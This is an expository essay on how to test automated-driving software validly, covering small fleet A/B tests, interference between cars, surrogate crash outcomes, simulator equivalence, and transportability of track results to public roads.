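Carmakers can send different software to different cars over the air, much as a website shows two versions of a page to different visitors. Software developers call this an A/B test. *Size matters?* (Liu, Mattos and colleagues, 2021), by researchers from Volvo Cars and two Swedish universities, describes an A/B test on 28 cars that a manufacturer had leased to its employees as family cars. The software being tested predicts a car's route to save energy.

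With so few cars, a single random split could easily have put most of the long-distance drivers in one group. The team therefore observed the cars for 20 weeks, generated 1,000 random splits into two groups of 14, and chose the one in which the groups were most alike on six measures of use. One group then ran the new software for two weeks. Its energy use was lower by 0.18 on a scale from 0 (the lowest observed value) to 1 (the highest). A before-and-after comparison of the same cars gave a reduction of 0.134.

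The experiment could be this small because energy use can be measured on every trip, whereas crashes are rare. The 28 cars covered 205,000 km (127,000 miles) in the 20 weeks of observation. At four injury crashes per million miles, they would be expected to have about 0.5 injury crashes over that distance, and about 0.05 during the two weeks of the experiment.

The group's next and larger study, *Bayesian causal inference in automotive software engineering and online evaluation* (Liu, Mattos and colleagues, 2022), covered 1,364 vehicles in Sweden, and none of its three comparisons was fully randomised:

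- **Route prediction.** The researchers gave the new software to 38 employee-leased cars and compared them with similar cars drawn from 1,100 others, matching on 14 characteristics. Fuel use was lower by 0.024 or 0.036 on the scaled measure, depending on the matching method.
- **Battery temperature.** They compared changes in consumption over two months among 176 electric cars. It rose by 13.9 Wh/km in cars with the new software and by 13.6 in the others. The paper prints the difference as −0.280, a saving, but its own averages give about +0.28, a slight increase.
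- **Hybrid driving mode.** On 50 plug-in hybrids, the software changed its behaviour when it predicted a trip longer than the electric range, so the researchers compared fuel use on trips on either side of that distance.

Their reasons for not randomising across the whole fleet are that there are few cars of any one model, that sending new safety-critical software to many customers at once is undesirable, and that it can be unethical without the owners' explicit consent. Mattos and Liu (2022), in *On the Use of Causal Graphical Models for Designing Experiments*, likewise write that conditions in the car industry rule out full randomisation in most cases. Carmakers will find it even harder to randomise software that steers than software that saves energy.

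### Software that changes during the trial

The software will go through many versions during a year-long trial. Suppose the cars in the treatment arm drive half their miles with a version that has three injury crashes per million miles and the other half with a version that has one. The trial would measure an average rate of two, which is not the rate of either version. If the developer wrote the second version in response to crashes in the trial, the outcome has also affected the treatment.

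One solution is to freeze the software, but then the experimenters have to withhold known improvements from cars on public roads, which raises the question of how much risk is permissible. Another is to redefine the treatment so that cars in one arm receive every update and cars in the other keep the original version. This experiment is valid, but it measures the benefit of the whole update programme and does not show whether the latest release is safe. Testing each release against its predecessor would answer that question, but most releases make only a small difference. To detect a fall from 4 to 3.6 injury crashes per million miles, each arm would have to drive 372 million miles.

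The largest field test of traffic control by partly automated cars shows how quickly software can change. In November 2022, a consortium of American universities and its partners put 100 cars with Level 2 automation on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The cars' speed control could smooth out stop-and-go waves, in which dense traffic repeatedly slows and speeds up without any obstacle. The cars ran in the morning rush hour on five days, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), and the team tried several control methods.

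*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a central planner that sent target speeds to the cars and a controller in each car that carried them out. The team expected to understand the road fully only once testing began, so it built the system from interchangeable parts and could choose the controller for the next test using data less than 24 hours old. This is sensible engineering, but if Wednesday's controller does better than Tuesday's, the reason may be the controller or Wednesday's traffic.

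### Cars that change the traffic around them

The purpose of the Nashville test was to let a few cars change the behaviour of many. This kind of influence undermines an ordinary randomised trial, because the usual calculation assumes that a treatment affects only the unit that receives it. Statisticians call it interference when a treated car also alters the traffic that control cars meet.

A single controlled car can have a large effect on the traffic around it. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) reports that one such car damped the waves that formed among 21 or 22 vehicles on a circular track 260 metres around. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for one of the 100 cars on the Nashville motorway, which drove in one of four lanes. Cameras above the road recorded every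 vehicle. The variance of speed was 50% lower over the 1.4 km behind the controlled car than in front of it. The effect was strongest within 200 to 400 metres, and oscillations reappeared at about 600 metres.

That comparison was not randomised and covers only one car during one rush hour. A wave might have weakened by itself between the traffic in front of the car and the traffic behind it, though the contrast with neighbouring lanes makes this less likely. The comparison also measured how smoothly traffic flowed, not crashes. Still, if the effect is even roughly that large, a control car 300 metres behind a treated one is no longer driving in ordinary traffic.

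Interference can make a new version look better or worse than it is. Suppose all cars in an area have 4 injury crashes per million miles, and a new version that brakes more abruptly prevents one of those four. But the abrupt braking surprises other drivers and adds 0.5 to the rate of every car nearby, treated or not. Treated cars then have a rate of 3.5 and control cars 4.5, an apparent benefit of 1.0. Without the new version, both rates would have been 4.0, so the rate fell by only 0.5 in treated cars and rose by 0.5 in control cars. With equal mileage in both arms, the total number of crashes is unchanged. A version that smooths traffic looks less beneficial than it is, because control cars share the benefit and the difference between the arms shrinks.

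Researchers can reduce the problem by assigning whole roads, towns or days to a version, so that treated and control cars rarely meet, but this leaves far fewer units to randomise. If the three mornings with the controllers switched on had been chosen at random from the five Nashville mornings, there would have been only ten possible arrangements. Even if all three had gone better than the other two, there would have been a one-in-ten probability of that result by chance alone, however many thousands of vehicles the cameras had recorded.

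Another approach is to treat so few vehicles that the rest of the traffic is barely affected. The 1,845 bicycles with running lights were in a municipality of about 180,000 people, so they can have had little effect on the control group. But such a trial measures the effect at low uptake, and Lahrmann and colleagues expect a cyclist's own benefit to fall as more cyclists become conspicuous, because they compete for drivers' attention. They think the total number of accidents would still decrease. Similarly, an ADS that does well as one car in a hundred may have different effects when it makes up half the traffic.

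### Outcomes that stand in for crashes

Researchers have a strong reason to count hard braking instead of crashes, because 35,000 miles are enough to detect a 20% fall in hard braking. But hard braking is an informative substitute only if a change in it brings a corresponding change in crashes, and a correlation between the two in ordinary driving does not guarantee that it will.

Suppose cars brake hard once every 100 miles, and one such event in 10,000 ends in an injury crash, which makes one crash per million miles. Another three per million miles happen without any hard braking, because the car never detected the hazard. A new version that brakes hard 20% less often, with the same risk per event, lowers the total from 4 to 3.8, a reduction of 5%. But if it brakes hard less often because it ignores more objects, and crashes without braking rise from 3 to 3.5, the total rises to 4.3, even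 though hard braking, the substitute outcome, has improved by 20%.

Research on cyclists' visibility relied on substitute outcomes for a long time. *Interventions for increasing pedestrian and cyclist visibility*, a systematic review, found 37 trials of how drivers respond to lights and bright materials, but none that measured collisions. The trials showed that fluorescent colours make people easier to detect in daylight, but how many collisions that would prevent remained unknown until researchers measured it.

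The choice of substitute outcome affects the result for automated driving functions. In autumn 2024 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and Vanderbilt University spent a week testing six cars with advanced Level 2 systems on the same stretch of Interstate 24. *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes* (Mattas, Vass and colleagues, 2025) identified 692 lane changes, some by the human driver and some by the system. In 161 of them, another of the team's cars was in the lane being entered, within 100 metres behind the car changing lanes. Only three of the cars provided enough data for the safety analysis.

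The researchers judged these lane changes in three ways. The first was the minimum distance to the car behind under UN Regulation 171, which does not apply in the United States. With speeds in metres per second, it is

$$s = 1.4\,(u_{rear} - u) + \frac{(u_{rear} - u)^2}{2 \times 3} + u$$

where u is the speed of the car changing lanes and u_rear that of the car behind. The 1.4 is a reaction time in seconds, the 3 is a deceleration in m/s², and the last term is a gap of one second. At 28 m/s in front of a car doing 30 m/s, the minimum is about 31.5 metres. The second measure was how hard a simulated attentive driver would have had to brake, and the third was how hard the driver behind actually braked.

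Both human drivers and automated systems often started lane changes at less than the regulatory distance. But the drivers behind braked less than expected from the distances or the simulation, because people tolerate a short gap for a while after someone moves in. The share of lane changes counted as unsafe therefore depends heavily on the measure used, and the experiment provides no crash data for checking any of the measures.

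The team also did not assign lane changes at random to the human or the system. The safety drivers used both as needed, to overtake or to get into formation for other tests, so human and automated lane changes may have happened in different situations. A coin toss before each planned lane change would have prevented this, at least for changes that the driver requests.

One assisted lane change forced the car behind to brake at more than 3 m/s², which is rare on a motorway, and the people in the cars considered it unsafe. A single event is weak evidence of how often this happens. Even if that system had made all 161 lane changes, the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere between 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 30. More attempts would have narrowed the range, but the researchers decided not to recreate the situation because they were on a public road.

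## Interventional equivalence between a test environment and real traffic

The team on Interstate 24 could have repeated the dangerous lane change as often as it liked on a test track or in a simulator. The results would apply to the motorway only if cars and drivers responded to an abrupt lane change in the test as they do on the motorway. Koopmann and colleagues express this condition as interventional equivalence. They take the term from Peters and colleagues, who distinguish three kinds of agreement between causal models.

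A causal model here is a causal graph plus a rule for each variable, which computes the variable's value from its direct causes and a random term for everything the graph leaves out. Two models are

- observationally equivalent if they predict the same frequencies for every combination of values when nobody intervenes,
- interventionally equivalent if they also predict the same frequencies after every intervention, and
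- counterfactually equivalent if they also agree on what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

"Every intervention" includes fixing several variables at once, assigning them at random, and replacing one rule with another, for example by making a driver respond later to brake lights.

### A simulator that replays recorded traffic

Suppose a researcher records 1,000 situations in which one car follows another. The car in front brakes hard in 20% of them. The driver behind brakes in 90% of those cases and in 10% of the others.

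| | Follower brakes | Follower does not brake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front car brakes hard | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Front car does not | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

A simulator that replays the recording reproduces this table exactly, so it is observationally equivalent to the recorded traffic. A developer now replaces the front car with an ADS and makes it brake hard in all 1,000 situations. On the road, 900 followers would brake, but in the replay only the 260 that braked in the recording do, because the replayed cars cannot react to the ADS.

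The developer would therefore see 740 followers drive on towards a braking car, when only 100 would do so in real traffic. That could lead to software that does not brake readily enough. The average causal effect of the front car's braking on the follower's is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in real traffic and zero in the replay.

A longer recording would not help, because the frequencies already match. Frequencies alone are weak evidence about causes. Peters and colleagues show that a model with arrows between all pairs of variables can reproduce any observed distribution, whichever way the arrows point, as long as they form no cycle. For example, a model in which the follower's braking causes the front car to brake also fits the table. In this model, the front car brakes in 69% of the cases in which the follower does (180 of 260) and in 2.7% of the others (20 of 740). This reversed model is absurd, but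 only an intervention shows that it is wrong. If an experimenter forces the front car to brake, the reversed model predicts that 26% of followers brake, as in the replay.

A simulated driver who brakes with a probability of 90% when the car in front brakes, and 10% otherwise, would make the simulator interventionally equivalent to the road for these two variables. The simulator might still be wrong about individual cases. Suppose a car crashes in 10% of emergencies with either of two software versions. In one model, both versions crash in the same emergencies. In another, the new version avoids every crash the old one has but crashes in an equal number of other emergencies. A randomised trial would give a crash rate of 10% in each arm under both models, so no trial of the two versions can show which model is right. But the new version would have prevented a particular crash of the old one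 only under the second model.

Interventional equivalence is enough to answer the four questions that Koopmann and colleagues ask about an influencing factor, because none of them concerns a particular case. It is not enough for accident reconstruction, which does concern a particular case.

### From single-variable trials to every intervention

Nobody can test every intervention, because the number of sets of variables that an experimenter could fix together grows exponentially with the number of variables. Peters and colleagues state that if two models agree on every experiment that randomises a single variable over its whole range, they agree on all interventions, including those on several variables at once. Thirty variables then require only 30 randomised experiments in each setting, provided that each experiment also records all the other variables.

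The result has two main conditions. The probability densities must be strictly positive, so that every combination of values is possible. Neither graph may contain an arrow that could be removed while keeping the graph consistent with the observed distribution.

So few experiments are enough because the graph can be recovered one variable at a time, starting with a variable that influences no other, such as critical braking. When experimenters randomise this variable, it becomes unrelated to everything else in the record. Under the two conditions, this happens only to a variable without outgoing arrows, so both models must place the same variable at the end of the graph. The other experiments show how that variable depends on the rest and, because no arrow is superfluous, which arrows point to it. Setting it aside and repeating the argument with the remaining variables recovers the whole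 graph and its probabilities.

This argument still holds when effects cancel. In the earlier example of an ADS that slows down when its wheels slip, randomising friction may not change the overall rate of critical braking. But the record also includes speed, and at any given speed, critical braking is still more common when friction is low.

The proof printed in the book argues differently, and one of its steps can fail. That step assumes that a direct cause always changes the overall frequency of its effect if it does not also act through the effect's other direct causes. Suppose swerving left rather than right avoids an obstacle on the right but hits one on the left, and obstacles are equally common on both sides. When the direction is randomised, the collision rate is the same for both directions, even though the direction is a direct cause of collisions. The result still holds because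 the experimenters also record where the obstacle was.

The result has limited practical use, however. To establish equivalence this way, researchers would have to run the 30 experiments in real traffic as well as on the track, over the full range of each variable, including sheet ice and emergency braking. The track was supposed to replace those real-traffic experiments. The result does spare researchers from testing combinations of variables.

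Real traffic also violates the condition that every combination is possible. Ice does not form on a road when the air is at 30 °C, but a track engineer can lay an equally slippery surface at that temperature.

### A combination that no single-variable trial reaches

Peters and colleagues set their readers a problem that shows what can go wrong when some combinations never occur. Two models share the structure

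$$X = N_X, \qquad Y = X + N_Y, \qquad Z = f(X, Y) + N_Z$$

where the three random terms are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The task is to choose a different function f for each model so that the models agree on all observations and all single-variable interventions but disagree when an experimenter fixes two variables.

For a driving version, let X be the front car's speed relative to the usual speed on that road, in units of 10 km/h. Y is the same for the car behind, whose driver stays within 10 km/h of the car in front. Z is a score for how critical the situation is. One solution is

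$$f_1(x,y) = y - x$$

$$f_2(x,y) = (y - x) + \max(0, |x| - 1)\cdot\max(0, |y - x| - 1)$$

In the first model, criticality depends only on how fast the follower is closing in. The second adds a term that is zero unless |x| and |y − x| both exceed 1.

| Experiment | x | y − x | Extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| Front car set to −3 | −3 | −1 to 1 | 0 |
| Follower set to 3 | −1 to 1 | 2 to 4 | 0 |
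| Front car set to −3, follower to 0 | −3 | 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

Setting Z cannot distinguish the models either, because the intervention replaces the rule that contains f. No number of single-variable trials could therefore tell them apart. A single run with both cars' speeds fixed as in the last row would be enough, because the first model then gives scores between 2 and 4 and the second gives scores between 6 and 8.

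If experimenters slow only the front car, the follower slows too. If they hold only the follower at a high speed, it closes in on a car moving at an ordinary pace. The models differ only when the front car is unusually slow or fast and the follower fails to adapt, for example because the front car slows for a queue and the follower's sensors fail to detect the slowing. Safety engineers worry about this combination of a rare situation and a rare failure. A simulator could match real traffic in every single-factor trial and still be wrong in this case.

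The remedy is to set both variables at once, as geneticists do when they disable two genes in the same organism. Engineers can do this on a track with a robot-driven target, but in public traffic it would mean driving a car towards the back of a queue without slowing down.

### Indicators of a mismatch

An engineer is more likely to have data from both settings than a full set of experiments. Koopmann and colleagues propose three indicators of how well a model represents the way an influencing factor arises, each equal to zero for a perfect match. They demonstrate the indicators on two small models of heavy rain, one standing for reality and the other for an expert's attempt to represent it. Heavy rain has different direct causes in the two models. The other variables are season, climate region, the car's speed and its braking distance.

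| What the indicator compares | Value | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| How often heavy rain occurs | 0 | A wrong overall frequency |
| How heavy rain depends statistically on other variables | 0.0141 | Wrong associations |
| How strongly variables act through their outgoing arrows | 0.0181 | Wrong causal strengths |

The expert's model has the right frequency of heavy rain, so the frequency indicator is zero even though the causes are wrong. The indicator of associations detects the error, but Koopmann and colleagues note that it can support observational equivalence at most. For the indicator of causal strengths, they calculate the influence of each variable except heavy rain, once from real data and once from the model's data, and then take the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

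The values 0.0141 and 0.0181 are on different scales, so the larger one does not indicate a worse mismatch. There is also no threshold for an acceptable value. Koopmann and colleagues offer the indicators as guidance for experts and leave statistical tests to later work.

A more serious limitation is that the indicators can't detect the flaw in the replay simulator, which fails as soon as anyone intervenes. Its data are identical to the real data, so an engineer who analysed both data sets with the same causal graph would get zero on all three indicators, including the causal one. The causal indicator gets its causal information from the graph that the analyst supplies, and its calculation involves no intervention. It also compares only the strengths of effects, so it can miss an arrow whose effect is equally strong but opposite in the two settings.

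Koopmann and colleagues suggest a further check on simulators. A causal graph often allows several ways of correcting for confounding, each using a different set of variables, and all of them should give the same causal effect. If they give different effects in the simulator's data, the simulator probably does not follow the graph. Passing this check does not show that the simulator matches the road, because a simulator can follow the graph and still use the wrong numerical values.

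The graph also serves as a list of requirements for the simulator. If it has an arrow from black ice to friction but the simulator ignores black ice when it computes friction, then adding black ice changes neither friction nor anything that depends on it. Koopmann and colleagues wrote in 2022 that there was no widely applicable measure of simulator validity with an agreed threshold. They would therefore build the causal model from real-world data and use simulators only afterwards, to test safety principles.

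### Whether wetting a track is the same intervention as rain

Testing for interventional equivalence means comparing the effect of making the road wet, written do(road = wet), in a model of the test track and a model of the public road. On a track, engineers carry out this intervention with sprinklers. On a public road, rain wets the surface, but it also darkens the sky, covers windscreens and makes other drivers slow down. If cars stop in 40 metres on the wet track and in 50 metres in the rain, wetness may affect braking differently in the two settings, or the rain's other effects may explain the difference.

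A natural rule is that an action counts as an intervention on wetness if it sets wetness to the intended value and leaves unchanged how every other variable depends on its causes. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, prove that this rule is circular. Under it, an action counts as a given intervention exactly when it produces the result the model predicts for that intervention. Any model that fits ordinary observations is then automatically right about interventions, because an action with a different result does not count as that intervention.

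For example, the follower's braking has no causes in the reversed model of the two cars, so the model predicts that 26% of followers will still brake when an experimenter forces the front car to brake. In the experiment, 90% do. A defender of the model can reply that the experimenter must have changed the follower's behaviour too, so the experiment was not an intervention on the front car alone. By the natural rule this reply is correct, and the experiment does not refute the model, even though the model is absurd.

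Jørgensen and colleagues also show that there is no easy repair. They list four reasonable demands on a rule for matching actions to interventions:

- An action that produces the result predicted for an intervention counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
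- An action that creates dependencies ruled out by the graph does not count as an intervention.

Any rule that meets all four demands coincides with the circular one, so engineers have to give up at least one demand. For instance, they could count an action as an intervention on the front car whenever it makes that car brake as intended, even if it also changes something else. The 90% result then refutes the reversed model, but side effects can also refute a correct model. If the engineers wet the track only at night, their test of wetness also includes the effect of darkness. Another proposed rule accepts only the simplest action that gives the variable its value, which would favour wetting the track over wetting it and switching off the lights.

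Part of the trouble comes from variables that combine things with different effects. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with total cholesterol, the sum of two kinds that have opposite effects on heart disease. In their invented numbers, adding one unit of the harmful kind raises the disease score by 2, while adding one unit of the protective kind lowers it by 1. A model that includes only the total, fitted to ordinary observations, wrongly predicts a rise of 0.5 in both cases.

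"Wet road" similarly combines separate variables. The friction graph of Koopmann and colleagues has one variable for the thickness of the water film and another for contamination with leaves, soil or oil. Sprinklers on clean asphalt change only the film, whereas rain may fall on a road that already has oil on it.

Peters and colleagues acknowledge that people can test a causal model only if they agree on what the randomised experiment should look like, and they warn against writing down a model when it is unclear how anyone could randomise its variables. Before a track test, engineers should specify which action stands for which intervention and what result would count against the model. They can test a claim about one millimetre of clean water on asphalt in daylight, but a claim about "wet roads" is so vague that a failed test could be explained away.

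### Variables that the track does not have

The definition of equivalence assumes that both models contain the same variables, but a track may have no cyclists, parked vans or oncoming traffic. This mismatch becomes more visible when the variables are finer. Beckers (2020), in *Equivalent Causal Models*, proposes that models sharing only some of their variables are equivalent if they agree on all the essential causal information about the variables they share. Intermediate steps do not matter, so a model in which friction affects braking directly can be equivalent to one in which friction affects braking through available deceleration.

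Background variables that only the larger model contains are harder to deal with. Beckers compares the models with those variables held at one setting and ignores all other settings. A track could therefore be equivalent to a public road that happens to have no cyclists or oncoming traffic. That equivalence need not hold when there are cyclists on the same road, because a driver who would otherwise swerve may have to brake.

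### Feedback between road users

The definitions so far also assume a graph without cycles, in which no variable influences itself through others. Traffic often violates this assumption because drivers respond to each other. For example, a merging driver and a driver already on the motorway each adjust to the other, so the graph needs an arrow in each direction. Koopmann and colleagues left other vehicles out of their friction graph, but they expect cycles once a model includes other vehicles.

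Cycles can leave a causal model without a definite prediction. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2016) gives a minimal example with two variables that each copy the other. Similarly, if two drivers side by side each match the other's speed, 30 km/h satisfies both rules, and so does 80 km/h. If one of them instead wants to be 1 km/h faster while the other still matches, no pair of speeds satisfies both rules, whereas real drivers would speed up until something stopped them.

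An intervention can also destroy a solution that existed before. Suppose car A drives at car B's speed plus a margin m, and A's software chooses the margin that brings A to 50 km/h. B copies A:

$$a = b + m, \qquad m = 50 - b, \qquad b = a$$

The only solution is a = b = 50 and m = 0. If an experimenter fixes m at 5, the equations become a = b + 5 and b = a, which contradict each other. A cyclic model can thus fit ordinary traffic perfectly and still have no solution for an experiment.

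Bongers and colleagues extend the definitions of equivalence to such cases, so that two models must also match when they have several solutions or none. They also identify a class of "simple" cyclic models in which every subset of the variables has exactly one solution given the rest. These models keep a unique prediction under every intervention that fixes variables at chosen values. For example, let each driver go at 25 km/h plus half the other's speed:

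$$a = 25 + 0.5b, \qquad b = 25 + 0.5a$$

Both then drive at 50 km/h, and if an experimenter holds A at 40, B settles at 45. If the drivers take turns to respond, any deviation from 50 halves with each response. With the rules a = 2b − 50 and b = 2a − 50, the only solution is still 50 km/h for both, but a deviation doubles with each response, so the cars would never reach that solution from any other speeds.

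The more general remedy is to include time. B's current speed then depends on A's speed a moment earlier, and A's next speed depends on B's current speed, so every arrow points forward in time and the cycle disappears. Koopmann and colleagues propose this for future work. Including time makes the graph much larger, since the speeds of two cars over ten seconds, at ten steps a second, become 200 variables. It also conflicts with the condition that every combination of values is possible, because a car cannot lose 50 km/h in a tenth of a second without a collision. The shortcut from single-variable trials to every intervention is therefore not guaranteed for models that describe interaction between cars step by step.

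### Whether one result needs full equivalence

If a test environment and real traffic are interventionally equivalent, every trial result carries over, because each trial is one of the interventions on which the two models agree. Koopmann and colleagues treat this equivalence as the minimum that a transfer typically requires. But the replay simulator, which is badly wrong about followers, might still compute the braking car's stopping distance correctly. That distance depends on the car's speed, brakes and tyres and on the road, and the follower's inability to react affects it only if there is a collision. Transferring a single result may therefore not require full equivalence.

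## Weaker conditions for transferring a single result

An engineer who tests emergency braking on a track usually wants to know only how much the same function would reduce collisions on public roads. For that, the track and the road need not match in how drivers merge or react to a lane closure. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when a single causal effect carries over between settings that differ. They call an effect transportable if researchers can compute it for the target setting by combining the experimental results with ordinary observations from that setting.

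### Selection diagrams

A selection diagram starts from a causal graph that both settings share. The analyst then adds a selection node with an arrow into each variable that may respond differently to its direct causes in the two settings, or whose background factors may differ. A variable without a selection node is assumed to work the same way in both settings, so omitting an arrow is again the strong assumption. If every variable has a selection node, the experiment contributes nothing, and the engineer has to learn everything from data in the target setting.

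A minimal diagram for emergency braking has three arrows:

- emergency braking → collision
- light → collision
- selection node → light

The last arrow means that darkness may be more common on the road than on the track. No selection node points to collision, which represents the assumption that the function works equally well in both places under the same lighting.

A set of variables Z is sufficient for the transfer if it blocks every path from a selection node to the outcome, once the analyst has deleted all arrows into the treatment. Put differently, if we know Z and the treatment, learning whether a run took place on the track or on the road must not change our prediction of the outcome. In this diagram the only path from the selection node runs through light, so light is sufficient. If Z also consists of things settled before the treatment, the effect in the target follows from the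 transport formula

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

where the asterisk marks the target setting. The engineer takes the result within each condition z from the trial and weights it by how common z is in the target.

Some differences between test conditions and public roads don't prevent a result from transferring. For example, drivers on public roads may switch the function off more often than test drivers do, which adds a selection node pointing to the treatment. The analyst can ignore this node because the experimenter sets the treatment regardless of what drivers would have chosen.

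### Emergency braking in daylight and in the dark

Suppose a randomised track trial gives the results below. All figures are invented. A conflict is a situation that may end in a collision.

| | Collisions without the function | Collisions with it | Reduction | Share of track runs | Share of road conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 80% | 30% |
| Dark | 50% | 45% | 5 points | 20% | 70% |

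The average reduction on the track is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25 percentage points. On the roads it is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 5 = 12.5 points, half as much, even though the function's effect in each light condition is the same as on the track.

The track and the roads in this example are not even observationally equivalent, because darkness is more common on the roads, yet the result still transfers. Interventional equivalence, which Koopmann and colleagues typically require, is therefore sufficient for transfer but not necessary.

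The weights must be shares of conflicts, not of miles. If only a quarter of the miles were driven in the dark, weighting by miles would give 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 5 = 23.75 points, nearly double the true benefit.

Reweighting also reduces precision, because the rarest kinds of run on the track may get the most weight in the estimate for the road. With 2,000 runs, half of them with the function, the 12.5-point estimate has a standard error of about 3.5 points, nearly all of it from the 400 runs in the dark. Another 400 runs in the dark would reduce the standard error to about 2.5 points, while another 400 in daylight would barely change it. Frattini, Torkar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods*, similarly advise researchers who already have a sample of students to recruit a few senior engineers instead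 of many more students.

They also simulated an experiment in which inexperienced people were more likely to take part and benefited more from the treatment. The true average benefit was 16.7. A plain comparison of the two groups greatly overestimated it. A regression that assumed the benefit changed linearly with experience still overestimated it, because the true relationship was curved. Two methods that used the distribution of experience in the whole population gave estimates close to the true value, although one method's estimates varied widely between repetitions. An engineer who measures light on a continuous scale, instead of sorting runs into day and night, must also model the shape of the relationship correctly.

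### Conditions that the treatment itself changes

The formula needs different weights when the treatment affects Z and Z affects the outcome. Suppose new software slows the car when it detects a slippery surface. Critical braking occurs in 10% of slippery situations if the car has slowed and in 30% if it has not. On the track the software detects the surface in 90% of runs, so the rate falls from 30% to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 30 = 12%. On the road it detects only 40% of slippery surfaces, so the rate falls to 22%, a reduction of 8 points instead of 18.

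Here the weight is how often cars with the software slow down on the target roads. Engineers can learn this from vehicle logs with far less driving than counting collisions would require. But the calculation fails if something unrecorded, such as traffic density, affects both whether the car slows and whether it has to brake hard.

### Differences that block the transfer

A track trial uses a dummy in place of a pedestrian. If the car's sensors detect the dummy more easily than a person in a dark coat, the difference between the settings acts directly on the outcome. The selection node then points to collision, and no choice of Z can block that path. Suppose 25% of daylight conflicts with real pedestrians end in a collision when the function is used, instead of the 10% measured with the dummy. The daylight reduction is then 15 points, and the reduction on the roads is 8 points rather than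 12.5, an error that can't be detected from the track data.

Pearl and Bareinboim point out that the effect may still be computable in such a case, if nothing confounds treatment and outcome on the road. The engineer can then compare cars with and without the function in ordinary traffic, but no longer needs the track trial.

A better remedy is to find out what makes the dummy different. If only its radar reflection and movement matter, the analyst can add those two variables to the graph and point the selection nodes at them. The two variables are then enough to transfer the result, provided that engineers measure both in real pedestrians and vary them in the dummy over the same range. This claim depends on the list of differences being complete.

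Further assumptions can allow a result to transfer under weaker conditions. Pearl and Bareinboim describe their conditions as a worst case, in which any variable may change the size of the effect. If using a dummy changed the collision rate by the same number of percentage points with and without the function, the reduction would transfer even though the rates did not. That is implausible here, because easier detection helps only the cars that have the function.

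A difference that nobody measured is harder to notice. Suppose the engineers run the trial in December and record the time of day of each run but not the light. On the track, 20% of runs take place after 5 p.m., all in the dark. The target is traffic in June, when 70% of conflicts happen after 5 p.m. but only 20% in the dark. An engineer who reweights by time of day gets 12.5 points. The correct answer is the unadjusted 25, since darkness is equally common in both settings. Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point with language skills that stand in for age, and show that nobody can tell from the recorded data which calculation is right. The engineer has to know that time of day affects the result only through the light.

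Adding a variable can thus spoil a transfer that would have worked without it. *Transportability without Graphs* (Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou, 2026) proposes a way to choose the variables from data when the causal graph is unknown. For each candidate set, the method compares outcomes in the experiment with outcomes in ordinary observations from the target. If the two agree within every condition, the set probably both removes confounding in the target and permits the transfer, unless two errors happen to cancel. In the braking example, cars on the road would need the same four collision rates as cars on the track. The method performed well on simulated and partly simulated data, but it needs enough road conflicts, with and without the function, to estimate those rates. It also gives no answer when the road data are confounded, even if the trial result would transfer.

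Finally, reweighting cannot supply a result for a condition the trial left out. Suppose 10% of road conflicts occur in fog, the track runs included no fog, and the other 90% divide between day and night as before. That 90% contributes 0.9 × 12.5 = 11.25 points. In fog, the function could in principle prevent a collision in every conflict or cause one in every conflict, so the overall reduction could be anywhere from 1.25 to 21.25 points. If the engineer can show that the function never makes things worse in fog, the lower limit rises to 11.25.

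### Approximate agreement between models

Transportability allows conditions to be more common in one setting than in another, but it assumes that results within each condition match exactly. No simulator achieves that, and a simulator usually has fewer variables than the traffic it represents. Causal abstraction theory addresses both problems by measuring how closely a coarse causal model matches a detailed one.

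Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, start with a rule τ that translates every detailed state into a coarse one, for example the state of four tyres on an uneven surface into a single coefficient of friction. An analyst can then predict the result of an intervention by two routes. One is to run the detailed model and translate its result. The other is to translate the intervention and run the coarse model. The coarse model is an approximate abstraction, with tolerance α, if the two results never differ by more than α:

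$$\max_{i,\,u}\; d\big(\tau(M_L(u,i)),\; M_H(\tau_U(u),\omega(i))\big) \le \alpha$$

M_L is the detailed model and M_H the coarse one, i is an intervention, and u stands for the background conditions. The maps ω and τ_U translate i and u, respectively, into the terms of the coarse model. The analyst chooses the distance d to suit the purpose, and the maximum covers only a list of allowed interventions. The condition is weaker than interventional equivalence because it permits a limited error and excludes interventions that are not on the list.

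The tolerance α means little without that list. Suppose a simulator computes braking distance as v²/2μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is gravitational acceleration, and real cars need 10% more. With a coefficient of 0.4, the simulated distance is 24.6 metres at 50 km/h and 98 metres at 100 km/h. So α is about 2.5 metres if the list stops at 50 km/h, but almost 10 metres if it extends to 100 km/h.

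Beckers and colleagues also define versions that average over background conditions. An average can hide the rare, large errors that matter most for safety. A simulator that is wrong by 10 centimetres in 99% of situations and by 20 metres in the other 1% has an average error of about 30 centimetres. For such cases, they also define the probability that the error exceeds a chosen limit. In this example, the probability of an error above 5 metres is 1%.

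*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tested more than thirty measures of whether a coarse model is valid. The tests used ten systems with known correct descriptions, including a gas, a predator–prey population and a computer processor, and paired each correct description with deliberately broken ones. Measures based on matching observations did not reliably distinguish the correct descriptions from the broken ones. The measures that succeeded in every test compared the results of interventions, including interventions on variables that the coarse model leaves out. For a driving simulator without wind, this would mean checking on the track that wind has no effect on the result.

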